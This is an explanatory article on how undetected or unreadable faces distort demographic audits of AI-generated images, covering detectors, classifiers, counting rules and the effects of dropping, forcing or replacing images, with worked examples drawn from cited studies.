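# How undetected faces distort demographic audits of AI-generated images

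## How a demographic audit of generated images works

An image generator, or text-to-image model, produces pictures from a written description called a prompt. The prompt "a photo of a nurse" specifies no gender, age or race, but almost any photo of a nurse shows someone with an apparent gender, age and race, so the generator fills in these details from patterns in its training data. In a demographic audit, researchers measure what the generator fills in by generating many images from neutral prompts like this one and counting how often the people in them look like women or men, Black or white, young or old. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, found that Stable Diffusion, a generator with openly available code, produced women in almost 100% of its images of nurses, while OpenAI's DALL-E 2 produced almost no women in its images of chief executives.

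People can do the counting. Naik and Nushi, for example, paid crowd workers to do it for the images from their neutral occupation prompts. For thousands of images, researchers often use two programs in sequence. A face detector finds the faces in each image, and an attribute classifier assigns a perceived gender, race or age to each face. The researchers then tally the labels and compare the percentages with a benchmark.

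### The prompt and the sample

Auditors word their prompts partly to get faces that software can read. Naik and Nushi tried several phrasings and settled on "a portrait of a ..." for DALL-E 2 and "a photo of a ..." for Stable Diffusion, in part because these produced real human faces that were prominent in the picture rather than covered, blurred or far away. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) asked for the face explicitly, with prompts such as "A photo of the face of an accountant." This is sensible for measurement, but the resulting percentages describe portraits, and a prompt for a nurse at work on a busy ward may produce a different mix of people.

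One image reveals little about a generator's tendencies, so auditors run each prompt repeatedly. Naik and Nushi kept the first 50 images with detected humans for each neutral prompt. For the prompt "person", 70% of DALL-E 2's images showed men, with a sampling error of roughly 13 percentage points in either direction. Klassert and colleagues used 1,057 prompts, with four images per prompt from each of five generators, none newer than 2024. Larger samples reduce sampling error, but they don't correct the error caused by systematically losing one kind of image.

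### What a face detector returns

A face detector locates the faces in an image. For each one, it returns a box (the coordinates of a rectangle around the face) and a confidence score. Some detectors return more. Google's *Face Detection* model card, for example, also lists up to 34 landmarks per face, such as the corners of the eyes, and the angles at which the head is turned, but no identity or demographic information. The second program alone assigns gender, race and age.

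The detector reports only candidates whose confidence score is above a threshold. Suppose an image of a nurse contains four candidates: the nurse's face at 0.97, a colleague half turned away at 0.55, a round wall clock at 0.40 and a surgeon in a mask at 0.35. A threshold of 0.3 returns all four, so the classifier assigns a gender to the clock. A threshold of 0.5 excludes both the clock and the surgeon, and a threshold of 0.8 also excludes the colleague. No threshold keeps all three people and excludes the clock, because the surgeon scores lower than the clock, so whoever picks the threshold has to choose between including a false face and missing a real one.

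Detector software lets users set this threshold. In *face_detector.py*, an example program for the widely used open-source library dlib, lowering the threshold returns more detections and raising it returns fewer. The documentation for MTCNN, another detector, gives a default of 0.8 for its final stage and recommends a higher value to users who get too many incorrect faces. The model card for *age gender race prediction*, a classifier on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a pipeline that accepts detections with scores as low as 0.10. Detectors use different scoring scales, so 0.10 in one is not directly comparable to 0.8 in another. Within any one detector, a lower threshold lets more difficult faces into the audit.

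Auditors can also control image size. dlib's *cnn_face_detector.py*, the example program for the library's more accurate neural-network detector, enlarges each image once so that the detector can find more faces. An auditor who skips that step to save computing time may detect fewer faces in the same images.

### FairFace, the usual classifier

Both audits above used FairFace for their automated labels. FairFace is both a dataset and the classifiers its creators trained on it. Kärkkäinen and Joo (*FairFace*, 2021) collected 108,501 face images, mostly from Flickr, and balanced them across seven race groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Earlier face datasets contained mostly white faces, and classifiers trained on them did worse on other groups.

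In the standard FairFace pipeline, dlib's neural-network detector finds the faces. A dlib function then crops each face with a small margin and aligns it, rotating and scaling the crop so that the features sit in roughly the same place every time. The classifier, a ResNet-34 neural network, scores each crop for the race groups, for male and female, and for nine age bands from 0–2 to 70 and over. The category with the highest score in each set becomes the label. Our nurse might be labeled female, Southeast Asian and 30–39.

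The margin around the face box can affect classification, and *age gender race prediction* reports that reducing it from 0.35 to 0.25 of the box size lowered the race score by 2.8 points. Some auditors also replace the detector. Klassert and colleagues kept the FairFace classifier but detected faces with YOLOv8, so two audits that both "used FairFace" can exclude different images.

According to the instructions in Kärkkäinen and Joo's code repository, the user supplies a list of image files, and the program saves the detected faces in one folder and writes the labels to a results table. The instructions cover images with several faces, all of which the program saves, but not images with no detected face. The classifier works on crops, so it has nothing to classify in those images, and they probably get no row in the table. A user would notice this only by comparing the number of images that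 went in with the number that came out. Other tools guess a label or substitute a new image.

Kärkkäinen and Joo built the FairFace dataset by running a face detector over Flickr photographs and keeping faces of at least 50 by 50 pixels. They trained and tested the classifier on faces that a detector had already found, so its accuracy figures apply only to detected faces. On FairFace's own images, the classifier matched the recorded gender about 94% of the time for both white and non-white faces. For race, with the groups merged into four, it matched 94% of the time for white faces and 75% for others. For age, it matched only about 60% of the time. An audit's gender percentages are therefore more reliable than its age percentages, even when the detector finds every face.

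Leaving out undetected faces can greatly change a headline number. In August 2019, Kärkkäinen and Joo gave 7,476 FairFace images to several commercial gender classifiers and computed accuracy twice, once counting undetected faces as errors and once excluding them. Microsoft's service detected about four in five faces, and its accuracy was 80.6% when undetected faces counted as errors and 97.5% when they were excluded. Both figures are correct, but the first measures accuracy across all faces and the second only across detected ones. An audit that reports shares of detected faces also describes only those faces, though its wording often suggests that it describes all of them.

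### Labelling the whole image

An auditor can also skip face detection and give the whole picture to a vision-language model, a system trained on images together with text. CLIP, from OpenAI, scores how well a picture matches a sentence, so an auditor can compare its scores for "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman" and choose the description with the higher score. BLIP-2 and its predecessor BLIP can answer a written question about a picture. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists both approaches among the standard automated audits.

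Such a model can use hair, clothing and build when the face is hidden, but these cues can also introduce bias. If its training data mostly paired nurses with women, it may label a masked figure in scrubs as a woman because of the scrubs. The audit then measures the labelling model's stereotype along with the generator's. In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues acknowledged that their labelling models had biases and declined to treat the output as ground truth.

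Labeling images through captions or answers to questions can also leave some images without a gender label. Luccioni and colleagues generated pictures for 146 professions, had one model write a caption for each, and had BLIP answer the question "What word best describes this person's appearance?" Nearly 98% of the captions contained a gendered word such as "man" or "woman", but only about 46% of BLIP's answers did. The researchers calculated the shares of men and women using only the outputs with a gendered word. For DALL-E 2, the two methods gave similar results, 80% men from captions and 78% from answers, which is mildly reassuring, although the second figure comes from fewer than half of the images.

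### Labels describe appearance

An auditor could ask whether the label on a photograph of a real person matches how that person identifies, but a generated figure has no identity to match. Luccioni and colleagues note that the figures in these images have no inherent gender or ethnicity, but have features that viewers interpret as social markers. Naik and Nushi accordingly write of "perceived" attributes.

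"Accuracy" here means agreement with human viewers. For FairFace, three crowd workers judged each face, and a label was accepted if at least two agreed. FairFace's makers then rechecked by hand the cases where a trained model disagreed with the label. Naik and Nushi also took a two-out-of-three vote on their generated images, and compared the human results with the automated ones. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for every group where they could compute it, apart from white people in the occupation images. This is good evidence that the two methods rank prompts in a similar order, but weaker evidence that the percentages are right, because a classifier that overstated the share of women by ten points everywhere would correlate perfectly.

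A person in a generated image can have a perceived gender even when the software doesn't detect their face. If viewers would see a masked surgeon as a man, for example, the software has failed to record the surgeon's perceived gender.

### From labels to a percentage

The simplest summary is the group share, which is the number of labels in a group divided by the total number of labels. If the classifier labels 72 faces as female and 8 as male, the female share is 72/80, or 90%.

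Whether 90% counts as skewed depends on the benchmark. Smith and colleagues distinguish demographic parity, which means equal shares, from proportional representation, which means shares that match census or labour statistics. The two benchmarks can lead to opposite conclusions. In Klassert and colleagues' results for English prompts, 74% of the faces in technical and engineering occupations were male, well above half. But when they compared their figures with German employment statistics, four of the five generators showed a smaller male skew in that category than the workforce does.

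Total variation distance reduces a comparison with either benchmark to one number. For observed shares $p_i$ and benchmark shares $q_i$, it is half the sum of the absolute gaps:

$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The total variation distance between the labels of the generated faces and a benchmark is the smallest fraction of labels that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Klassert and colleagues report that DALL-E 3's faces for English prompts were 43.0% White, 16.2% Black, 17.3% Asian and 23.5% Indian. These shares differ from a benchmark of 25% each by 18.0, 8.8, 7.7 and 1.5 percentage points, and half the sum of these gaps gives a distance of 0.18. The distance is 0.66 for Playground v2.5, whose faces were 91.5% White.

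The male-female difference score is the male share minus the female share. It runs from −1 (all women) to +1 (all men), and unlike total variation distance it keeps the direction of the skew. Here are both measures, worked out from the gender shares that Klassert and colleagues give for English prompts:

| Occupations | Female | Male | Distance from 50:50 | Male-female difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
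| Construction and maintenance | 14% | 86% | 0.36 | +0.72 |
| Service and hospitality | 49% | 51% | 0.01 | +0.02 |
| Healthcare and social services | 72% | 28% | 0.22 | −0.44 |

Pooling images across occupations can hide skew. A generator that depicts every builder as a man and every nurse as a woman has a difference score of zero across the two jobs together. Auditors therefore often compute a distance for each occupation and average the results. Klassert and colleagues use the mean absolute deviation from equal shares, which for two groups is the same as total variation distance. DALL-E 3 produced about as many women as men overall but still scored 0.195, so the score must come from a finer breakdown than the pooled total. Small samples inflate such averages because chance deviations in either direction count as skew. With four images per occupation, a generator that chose men and women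 with equal probability would average 0.19. Klassert and colleagues combined several prompt types, so they may have had more than four images per occupation, but some of the 0.195 is probably noise.

All of these measures use only the images that received labels. Klassert and colleagues used a face detection algorithm to exclude images with hidden faces or no faces. Yet they report a dataset of 21,140 images, which is exactly the number produced by 1,057 prompts with four images each from five generators. Either the filter removed nothing, they replaced the images it removed, or they counted the images before filtering, and the percentages mean something slightly different in each case. In the earlier example of 80 labelled nurses, if the generator had produced 100 images and the detector had found no face in 20 of them, the audit would still report 90% women, but that figure would describe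 only the 80 labelled images.

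## Which images and people an audit should count

Whether 90% is the right share of women for the 100 nurse images depends on which nurses the audit claims to describe. Suppose that 12 of the 20 images without a detected face show an empty supply room and the other eight show a nurse in a mask and cap. If viewers would take six of those masked nurses for men and two for women, then 74 of the 88 visible nurses, or 84%, would look like women. When the empty rooms are also counted, 74% of the images show a woman.

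An audit's target population is the set of images or people that its authors want the percentage to describe. A missed face is an error only if the person belongs to that set.

### Four possible targets

An auditor could aim to describe all returned images, with or without people in them, or all depicted people, including figures nobody could classify. A narrower target is judgeable people, the figures whose gender, age, race or skin tone a human viewer could state with some confidence. Narrower still is machine-readable faces, the ones that a particular detector finds and a particular classifier labels. These targets come apart on awkward images:

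| Image | Returned images | Depicted people | Judgeable people | Machine-readable faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welder in a closed mask | 1 | 1 | 1 if hair, build or hands give enough away | 0 |
| Person seen from behind | 1 | 1 | Usually 1 for gender, less often for race | 0 |
| Crowd of 30 | 1 | 30 | Perhaps the nearest 10 | Perhaps the nearest 6 |
| Cartoon doctor | 1 | 1, if drawings count | Often 1 for gender, less often for race | 0 or 1, depending on the detector |
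| Empty consulting room | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, barring a false detection |

The judgeable column depends on the attribute. A bare forearm shows skin tone but hardly distinguishes a Latino welder from a Middle Eastern one.

For a claim about what a generator shows the public, it is usually best to count the people whose demographics a viewer can judge, since perceived demographics are by definition what viewers perceive. Many audits instead count the faces that software can read. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) audits Stable Diffusion XL using a classifier built for the purpose, which starts by detecting faces.

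Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, came closer to counting the people whose gender can be judged. They detected whole bodies, cropped the image to each person and used a vision-language model to label each one female, male or "unclear/cannot tell". They dropped images with no people, images where nobody's gender was clear, and images showing both a man and a woman. If fewer than 100 of a generator's 200 images for a prompt remained, they also dropped that prompt for that generator.

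The study kept 2,293,295 of 3,217,000 generated images, or 71%. Depending on the generator, it kept 92–97% of the images for occupation prompts, but only 58–78% of those for prompts of the form "a person and" some object. The occupation results therefore describe nearly everything the generators drew for those prompts, while the object results describe only the prompts and images in which a clearly gendered person appeared. Detecting bodies rather than faces still leaves some images out, but an image is no longer excluded just because a welding mask hides the face.

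### The argument for dropping unreadable images

Most auditors who drop an image without a detected face don't argue for it, but the reasoning might go like this:

1. The image shows no visible face.
2. A figure without a visible face has no perceived demographic.
3. An image with no perceived demographic gives the audit nothing to count.
4. So the auditor loses nothing by dropping it.

The auditor doesn't know that premise 1 is true, only that one detector found no face at one threshold. The surgeon who scored 0.35 in the earlier example has visible eyes and a visible forehead, and a viewer would easily find the face.

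Premise 2 is false for many figures, including most people seen from behind. A beard below a pair of goggles, a long plait, a dress, broad shoulders or hands can all lead a viewer to see a man or a woman, and grey hair suggests age from any angle. The premise is more plausible for race, which viewers judge largely from the face. It is also true of some images, such as one of a person in a spacesuit with a mirrored visor. Human annotators could not determine the person's gender in about 12% of the 6,000 images used in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025).

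Whether premise 3 holds depends on what the audit measures. If it measures only people whose demographics can be judged, an image of a welder behind a mirrored visor contributes nothing, and the auditor should leave it out. If it measures all returned images, that image belongs in the denominator. Hidden faces on a third of a generator's welders are worth reporting, whatever the gender split among the rest.

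The conclusion also leaves out the people who see these pictures. A company that puts a masked welder on its website shows that welder to every visitor, whether or not a detector can find the face. There is some evidence that generated people affect how viewers judge real ones. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) had 570 US adults rate job applicants. Participants who had seen applicants paired with attractive AI-generated faces later advanced 72.5% of a set of real candidates to interview, compared with 77.4% of the same set for participants who had seen only unmodified real faces. All of those pictures showed faces, so the study is not direct evidence about masked or turned-away figures, but it makes it harder to assume that an image stops mattering once an audit drops it.

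An audit that counts only faces misses the rest of the image as well as some of the people. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) criticises earlier methods for focusing on attributes such as the gender of faces and overlooking bias elsewhere in the picture.

A good argument for dropping images is that the label may come from the labeller's stereotypes, as with the masked figure in scrubs. The welder is the worst case. If the mask hides everything and the labeller answers "man" because they assume welders are men, the label doesn't depend on what the generator drew, and the auditor would have done better to drop the image.

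Girrbach and colleagues cropped each person, partly to keep the background from driving the gender label, and allowed "unclear" as an answer. Their labelling model identified perceived gender with near-perfect accuracy when checked against human labels. But a crop around a welder still contains the mask and leather apron, which could affect the label. The accuracy figure is also an average over many images, most of which presumably show a face, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on the images that don't.

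The strength of the reply depends on which cue the viewer uses. One test is to imagine the same figure in the clothes of another occupation. If a viewer would still see a man, because of a beard or a build, the label is based on something the generator drew, and discarding it loses information. If the label would change with the clothes, the viewer inferred it from the occupation. The distinction isn't sharp, since reading long hair as female is also a stereotype. But an audit of perceived gender is meant to record what viewers perceive, and viewers do read long hair that way. The reply is a good reason to offer "unclear" as an answer and to hide the occupation from the labeller, but not to drop every figure without a detected face. Even where dropping is right, the audit should report how many images were dropped and why.

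### Several people in one image

When an image shows several people, the auditor also has to decide how much each of them counts.

An audit can count only the largest face in each image, as Alvero and colleagues did for 27 generators. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023), Shen, Du and colleagues also marked the largest face in their examples with two and three people. Another option is to pool every detected face across all images, as *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) does with FairFace labels. A third is to count each image once, as Google's *Imagen 3* (2024) report does when it sorts whole images by perceived age, gender and skin tone. Girrbach and colleagues also give each image a single gender, so they have to discard images that show both a man and a woman. An auditor who asked for two people can also keep only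 the images with exactly two detected faces.

Suppose a generator returns ten images for the prompt "a photo of two doctors":

- Five show a man in front and a woman behind him.
- Two show two men.
- Two show one woman alone.
- One shows a man at the front of a group with seven women.

Here is the share of women under each rule, first with every face detected, and then with the detector missing the woman in the background in three of the first five images:

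| Counting rule | Every face detected | Three background women missed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest face in each image | 20% (2 of 10) | 20% (2 of 10) |
| Every face | 58% (14 of 24) | 52% (11 of 21) |
| One vote per image, mixed images dropped | 50% (2 of 4) | 29% (2 of 7) |
| One vote per image, split among its faces | 54% (5.4 of 10) | 39% (3.9 of 10) |
| Only images with exactly two faces | 36% (5 of 14) | 25% (2 of 8) |

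So the same ten images can be counted as 20% or 58% female, even if the detector makes no mistakes. The 20% figure comes from the men standing in front, while the 58% figure is due in large part to the group picture, which supplies a third of all the faces.

Missed faces also affect the rules differently. The largest-face figure doesn't change, because the detector missed only small faces in the background. That stability is a practical advantage, but it comes from excluding everyone in the background, whether or not they are detected. The vote that drops mixed images is distorted most, because when the detector misses the woman in a mixed image, the image is counted as a vote for men instead of being dropped.

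Dropping mixed images has a further effect that would exist with a perfect detector. Suppose every image shows two people and the generator makes each one a woman with probability $p$, independently of the other. A fraction $p^2$ of the images show two women and $(1-p)^2$ show two men, so among the images that survive, the share of women is

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

With $p = 0.3$ this is $0.09/0.58$, or about 16%. A generator that depicts 30% of people as women would look nearly twice as skewed as it is. Girrbach and colleagues prompted for a single person, so the effect on their results is probably much smaller, but anyone who applies their filter to group scenes can expect it.

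Which rule is correct depends on the audit's purpose. Counting only the largest face is suited to studying who the main figure is. Counting every face is suited to studying the whole population of generated people, provided a few crowds don't dominate it. A split vote describes the typical image. Keeping only images with the expected number of faces is hard to justify for measuring a generator, because which images are kept then depends on how well the generator followed the prompt and how well the detector worked.

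### Who has which role, and who appears together

None of these rules accounts for which person has which role. Wan and Chang (2024), in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, showed how much stereotyping this can hide. Their Paired Stereotype Test uses prompts for two people in one image, one in a stereotypically male role and one in a stereotypically female role, such as a CEO and an assistant. Each figure scores +1 if its gender matches the stereotype for its role and −1 if it doesn't. The stereotype score is the average, multiplied here by 100, so 0 means that half the figures match and 100 means that all of them do.

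Wan and Chang report that over 74% of the paired images from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 showed occupational gender bias. The stereotype score for occupations was 10.00 when they asked for one person at a time and 47.38 when they asked for pairs. Most of the change came from stereotypically male occupations, whose score rose from −30.00 to 49.74. DALL-E 3 drew men in 35% of those roles when the person was alone and in about 75% when the image also included someone in a stereotypically female role.

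In the single-person images, women filled 65% of the stereotypically male roles and 75% of the stereotypically female ones, so with equal numbers of each they made up about 70% of the figures. In the pairs, they filled about 25% and 72.5%, or 49% overall. An audit that pooled every face would have recorded a shift from a surplus of women to near parity, even though the stereotyping became much stronger. The filter used by Girrbach and colleagues would have discarded every image of a male CEO with a female assistant.

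The evidence covers one generator, because Stable Diffusion failed to draw two people in most of the images Wan and Chang asked it for. The single-person scores are based on three images per role. The test also needs a separate label for each person. Wan and Chang relied mainly on human annotators. When they tried the BLIP question-answering model on the paired images, its answers had almost no agreement with the human labels. FairFace, which labels each face separately, agreed well with them.

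A pooled count can also conceal images in which everyone looks alike. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, used two measures for this reason. Their deviation ratio pools all detected faces and runs from 0 for equal group shares to 1 when everyone belongs to one group. Their intersectional entropy looks inside each image:

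$$H = -\frac{1}{\log \min(n, 8)} \sum_g p_g \log p_g$$

Here $n$ is the number of detected faces in the image, and $p_g$ is the share of them in group $g$, one of eight combinations of gender and race. $H$ is 0 if all the detected faces belong to the same group, and 1 if they are as varied as their number allows.

One measure can improve while the other worsens. Embedding Arithmetic, an earlier debiasing method, pushes everyone in a scene towards the same demographic group. On the generator FLUX.1-Dev, it cut the deviation ratio for race from 0.748 to 0.079, which is near-perfect balance across images by that measure, but average entropy fell from 0.524 to 0.285 because the people within each image became more alike. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's method steers each person separately and reached 0.299 on deviation and 0.794 on entropy.

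Missed faces can raise or lower the entropy. An image of two white men and an Asian woman has an $H$ of 0.58, which drops to 0 if the detector misses the woman and rises to 1 if it misses one of the men. The formula divides by zero when the detector finds only one face, so the auditor needs another rule for those images.

To check the FairFace classifier in the same study, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön generated groups in which everyone was supposed to share a gender and race, with prompts such as "a group of three Black women", and compared the classifier's labels with the request. They applied an exact-count filter, keeping only the images in which a detector found exactly the requested number of faces, which left 1,832 face crops. FairFace's labels matched the requested race for 95.7% of these crops and the requested gender for 99.7%.

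The filter is sensible for testing the classifier alone, since it removes blank images and images with the wrong number of people. But it also removes every image where the detector missed someone, and those probably contain more of the turned, small or half-hidden faces that are harder to classify. The main benchmark has 4,500 images per method for each generator, and its measures use however many faces the detector finds. The 99.7% may therefore overstate how well the classifier does on the benchmark faces.

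The study also may not have applied one counting rule throughout. Its definition of the deviation ratio counts every face, and the 150 images for each occupation should contain about 450 people. Yet all 60 gender ratios in the occupation-by-occupation results are multiples of 1/75, to the three decimals given. This pattern would result from 150 labels per occupation and would be very unlikely to occur by chance with 450, so the occupation figures probably use one label per image. The example of the ten doctors shows that this choice alone can change a result a lot.

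### Prompts and filters that require a frontal face

An auditor can avoid many of these problems by asking for portraits, as Klassert and colleagues did. Alvero and colleagues added "Make sure they are facing the camera with their full face visible" to the prompt for every system. *FairGen* (2024), a debiasing method, uses the template "a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person". Shen and colleagues requested "the faces of two" workers for their two-person images.

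This was the right choice for Alvero and colleagues, because they wanted to measure how attractive generated faces are, which requires a visible face. They also kept stylised and cartoon-like outputs, reasoning that these reflect how the systems behave. It is harder to tell how the prompt affected face detection. Their pipeline found a usable face in 94.9% of 94,249 photographs of real people, but they don't report a rate for the generated images. They describe the generated set both as 51,300 images and as 51,300 faces. That is exactly 1,900 for each of the 27 systems, so it is probably the number of images they requested.

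Asking a generator to show faces changes what a demographic audit measures. Suppose that for the plain prompt "a welder" it draws 50 men in closed masks, 30 men with their masks up and 20 women with their masks up. Women are 20% of the welders but 40% of the detected faces. Suppose the auditor then adds "with their full face visible" and the detector finds a face in all 100 new images. The new share of women describes only welders with their faces showing, and it could be 20%, 40% or something else, because the extra words may change whom the generator draws as well as how it draws them.

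Filters change the population after generation instead. Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, blend the images for a prompt into one composite portrait, so that members of the public can see at a glance whom a generator pictures as a doctor or a felon. Blending requires faces that line up. Their program removes any image in which it finds no face and then applies three tests of pose:

- The tip of the nose must lie within 4% of the image width of the midpoint between the eyes.
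- The distance from the nose to the nearer eye must be at least 65% of the distance to the farther eye.
- The horizontal distance between the eyes must be at least three times the vertical distance, which allows a head tilt of about 18 degrees.

The 4% rule is stricter on close-ups than on distant shots, because the same turn of the head moves the nose across more of the picture. If a generator tends to frame women more tightly than men, the rule will remove a larger share of women than of men, even if both turn their heads equally often.

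Ding and colleagues also removed non-photorealistic images for one of their 40 prompts, "receptionist", because clip-art dominated the first images and made that composite look unlike the other 39. The receptionist result therefore describes only photorealistic images, although the generator mostly produced drawings at first.

The filter affects the percentages of men and women as well as the portraits. Ding and colleagues tabulated these percentages for each prompt for a user study and, according to the supplement to *GLEaN*, calculated them from the images that went into the composites. They acknowledge that the landmark step may remove images of some demographic groups more than others if the generator distorts those groups' faces more often or more severely.

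One advantage of a filter over a portrait prompt is that the auditor still has the rejected images and can label a sample of them by hand to see whether they show a different mix of people. With a portrait prompt, the masked welders are missing from the start, so the auditor can learn about them only by running the plain prompt as well.

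## Skipping, guessing and replacing: what tools do with an unreadable image

Even after an auditor has decided whom to count, some images will contain no face that the software can use. What happens to them depends on the tool and its settings, and the user often gets no warning. There are five common outcomes:

- The tool drops the image and keeps no record of it.
- The tool forces a gender, race or age label onto the whole image.
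- The tool labels the wrong face, such as a visitor's face in the background.
- The tool finds a face but discards the label because the classifier's confidence is low.
- The auditor generates replacement images until a fixed number of them contain a detected face.

The earlier set of 100 nurse images shows how much this matters. It had 72 women's faces, eight men's faces, eight masked nurses (six of them men) and 12 empty rooms, and the correct share of women among the nurses was 84%. Here is what an audit would report instead, under some made-up but plausible assumptions:

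| Behaviour | Assumption | Labels | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop images without a detected face | None needed | 80 | 90% |
| Force a label onto those images | The tool answers "woman" for all 20 because of the scrubs and the hospital rooms | 100 | 92% |
| Label the wrong face | In five images of a female nurse, the tool labels a man behind her | 80 | 84% |
| Drop low-confidence labels | The classifier is unsure about ten of the women and six of the men | 64 | 97% |
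| Replace until there are 100 faces | The replacements come from the same prompt | 100 | 90% on average |

The wrong-face row shows the right answer because five wrong labels happen to offset the missing men. An auditor who compared only the totals would conclude that this pipeline worked best.

### Dropping and forcing

DeepFace, a widely used open-source library for face analysis, has a setting called "enforce_detection" that makes it stop with an error if it finds no face. The setting is on by default. An auditor with thousands of images can leave it on and write code that catches the error and moves on to the next image, which drops the unreadable one, or turn it off, which forces the library to analyze the image anyway.

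With the setting off, DeepFace treats the whole picture as the face. It returns a box and a numerical description of a "face" even for a completely black square. The option is meant for low-resolution images, where a real face may be too coarse for the detector to find. But it also applies to images with no people, such as an empty supply room, and the gender classifier must then give one of its two labels. An auditor who saves the box coordinates can look for these forced labels by searching for boxes that cover the entire image.

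The error from forced labels depends on how many there are and what they say. If a fraction $f$ of the images get a forced label, a share $m$ of those labels are "woman", and the share of women among the readable images is $p$, the audit reports

$$(1-f)\,p + f\,m$$

For the nurses, $f = 0.2$ and $p = 0.9$. The audit would report 82% women if the forced labels were split evenly, and 72% if they were all "man". When a labeller's guesses don't depend on the picture, $m$ is the same for every prompt, so forced labels pull every result towards $m$ and make the prompts look more alike than they are.

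Dropping unreadable images causes error if the people dropped have a different demographic mix from the rest, and there is reason to think they do. Yamani and Baslyman (2024) describe research on image search which found that pictures of men usually show more face relative to body than pictures of women do. If image generators reproduce this pattern, women's faces will be smaller on average, and a tool that often fails to detect small faces will drop a larger share of women than men.

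Dropping low-confidence labels is riskier in one respect, because the classifier's confidence depends on how the person looks. A woman with long hair and make-up is likely to get a higher confidence score than a woman with cropped hair in a helmet. A high confidence threshold therefore tends to keep the people who look most typical of their group, so an audit of stereotypes that discards everyone else will probably overstate the stereotyping.

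### Labelling a face in the background

A detector can find a real face that belongs to the wrong person. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, ran the FairFace program on about 1,500 celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset and on 10,000 computer-generated portraits. They show a CelebA image in which the program picked up a face from the background. They consider this a small problem if nobody supervises the output, and they defend using FairFace by citing its gender accuracy of 97.17% on CelebA and 94.46% on the generated portraits.

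They don't report how often FairFace picked the wrong face, but the accuracy figure can be used to roughly estimate the maximum. A wrong face leads to a wrong gender label only if the two people differ in perceived gender. Suppose they differ half the time and wrong faces caused all of the errors on CelebA, which affected 2.83% of images. FairFace would then have picked the wrong face in about 5.7% of images. The real rate is probably much lower, since classifiers also mislabel the right face.

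Both datasets are also easy in this respect, because nearly every picture shows one prominent person. An image of a surgeon may include a patient, and if a mask hides the surgeon's face, the detector may find only the patient's. Keeping only the largest detected face, a common precaution, doesn't help here because the surgeon's face wasn't detected.

Such errors can favour one gender. In Wan and Chang's paired images, DALL-E 3 usually drew men in the stereotypically male role and women in the stereotypically female one. If a detector missed the CEO and found the assistant, the audit would usually record a woman for the CEO prompt, making the generator look less stereotyped than it is.

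### Replacing images until a quota is full

If the generator produces each image independently, dropping images with no detected face and replacing them give the same distribution of labels within a prompt. Let $G$ be the label, and let $D = 1$ mean that the detector found a face. Under both methods, the labels have the distribution $P(G = g \mid D = 1)$. Replacement can seem more careful because every prompt ends up with the same number of faces.

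Now suppose the auditor regenerates each failed image until it contains a detected face. The chance that the first attempt succeeds with label $g$ is $P(G = g, D = 1)$. The chance that the first attempt fails and the second succeeds with label $g$ is $(1-d)$ times that, and so on. Adding up all the possibilities gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-d)^k\, P(G=g, D=1) = \frac{P(G=g, D=1)}{d} = P(G=g \mid D=1)$$

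So the replacements can't bring back the masked men, because the auditor discards every new masked man as well.

Replacement does change the sample size. With $d = 0.8$, filling a quota of 100 faces takes 125 images on average. An auditor who drops failures reports 80 faces from 100 images, so the reader can see that 20 are missing, but one who replaces them appears to have found 100 faces in 100 images. The margin of sampling error also shrinks from about 6.6 percentage points to 5.9, but the estimate is still centred on 90% instead of the correct 84%. With a quota of 1,000 faces, the margin would be under two points, and the correct figure would be well outside it.

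Dropping and replacing unreadable images can give different overall figures when an audit covers several prompts. If the earlier 100 welders (50 masked men, plus 30 men and 20 women with their masks up) are combined with 100 receptionists, 90 of them women and all with visible faces, women are 55% of the 200 people. Dropping the masked welders leaves 110 women among 150 faces, or 73%. Replacing them gives 100 welders who are 40% women on average, which brings the overall share of women to 65%. Replacement comes closer to the true figure here only because it restores the welders to half of the sample. Women still make up 40% of the welders on average, when the true share is 20%.

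Naik and Nushi used a similar quota, keeping the first 50 images with detected humans for each prompt. A quota of detected people should lose fewer masked workers than a quota of detected faces. An auditor who uses a quota can show the loss by publishing the number of images needed to fill the quota, since the quota divided by that number estimates $d$.

### Seven tools on the same 6,000 images

The best direct evidence on how tools handle unreadable images comes from *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, which compares seven tools on the same set of pictures. Its 100 prompts, such as "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer", cover 40 professions, 30 personality traits, and ten each of activities, objects and places. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3) and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 each generated 20 images per prompt.

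Two annotators independently sorted the images into male, female and "low-quality". Low-quality images showed no person, several people, or one person whose gender the annotators couldn't tell, for example because the face was blurred or out of sight. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). The annotators discussed their disagreements and labelled an image low-quality if they still couldn't agree.

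The annotators rejected 749 of the 6,000 images (12.48%) in this way, leaving 5,251 clear ones. The rejection rate was 18.30% for SDXL, 11.95% for Dreamlike and 7.20% for SD3. These rates are high for prompts that explicitly asked for one real person.

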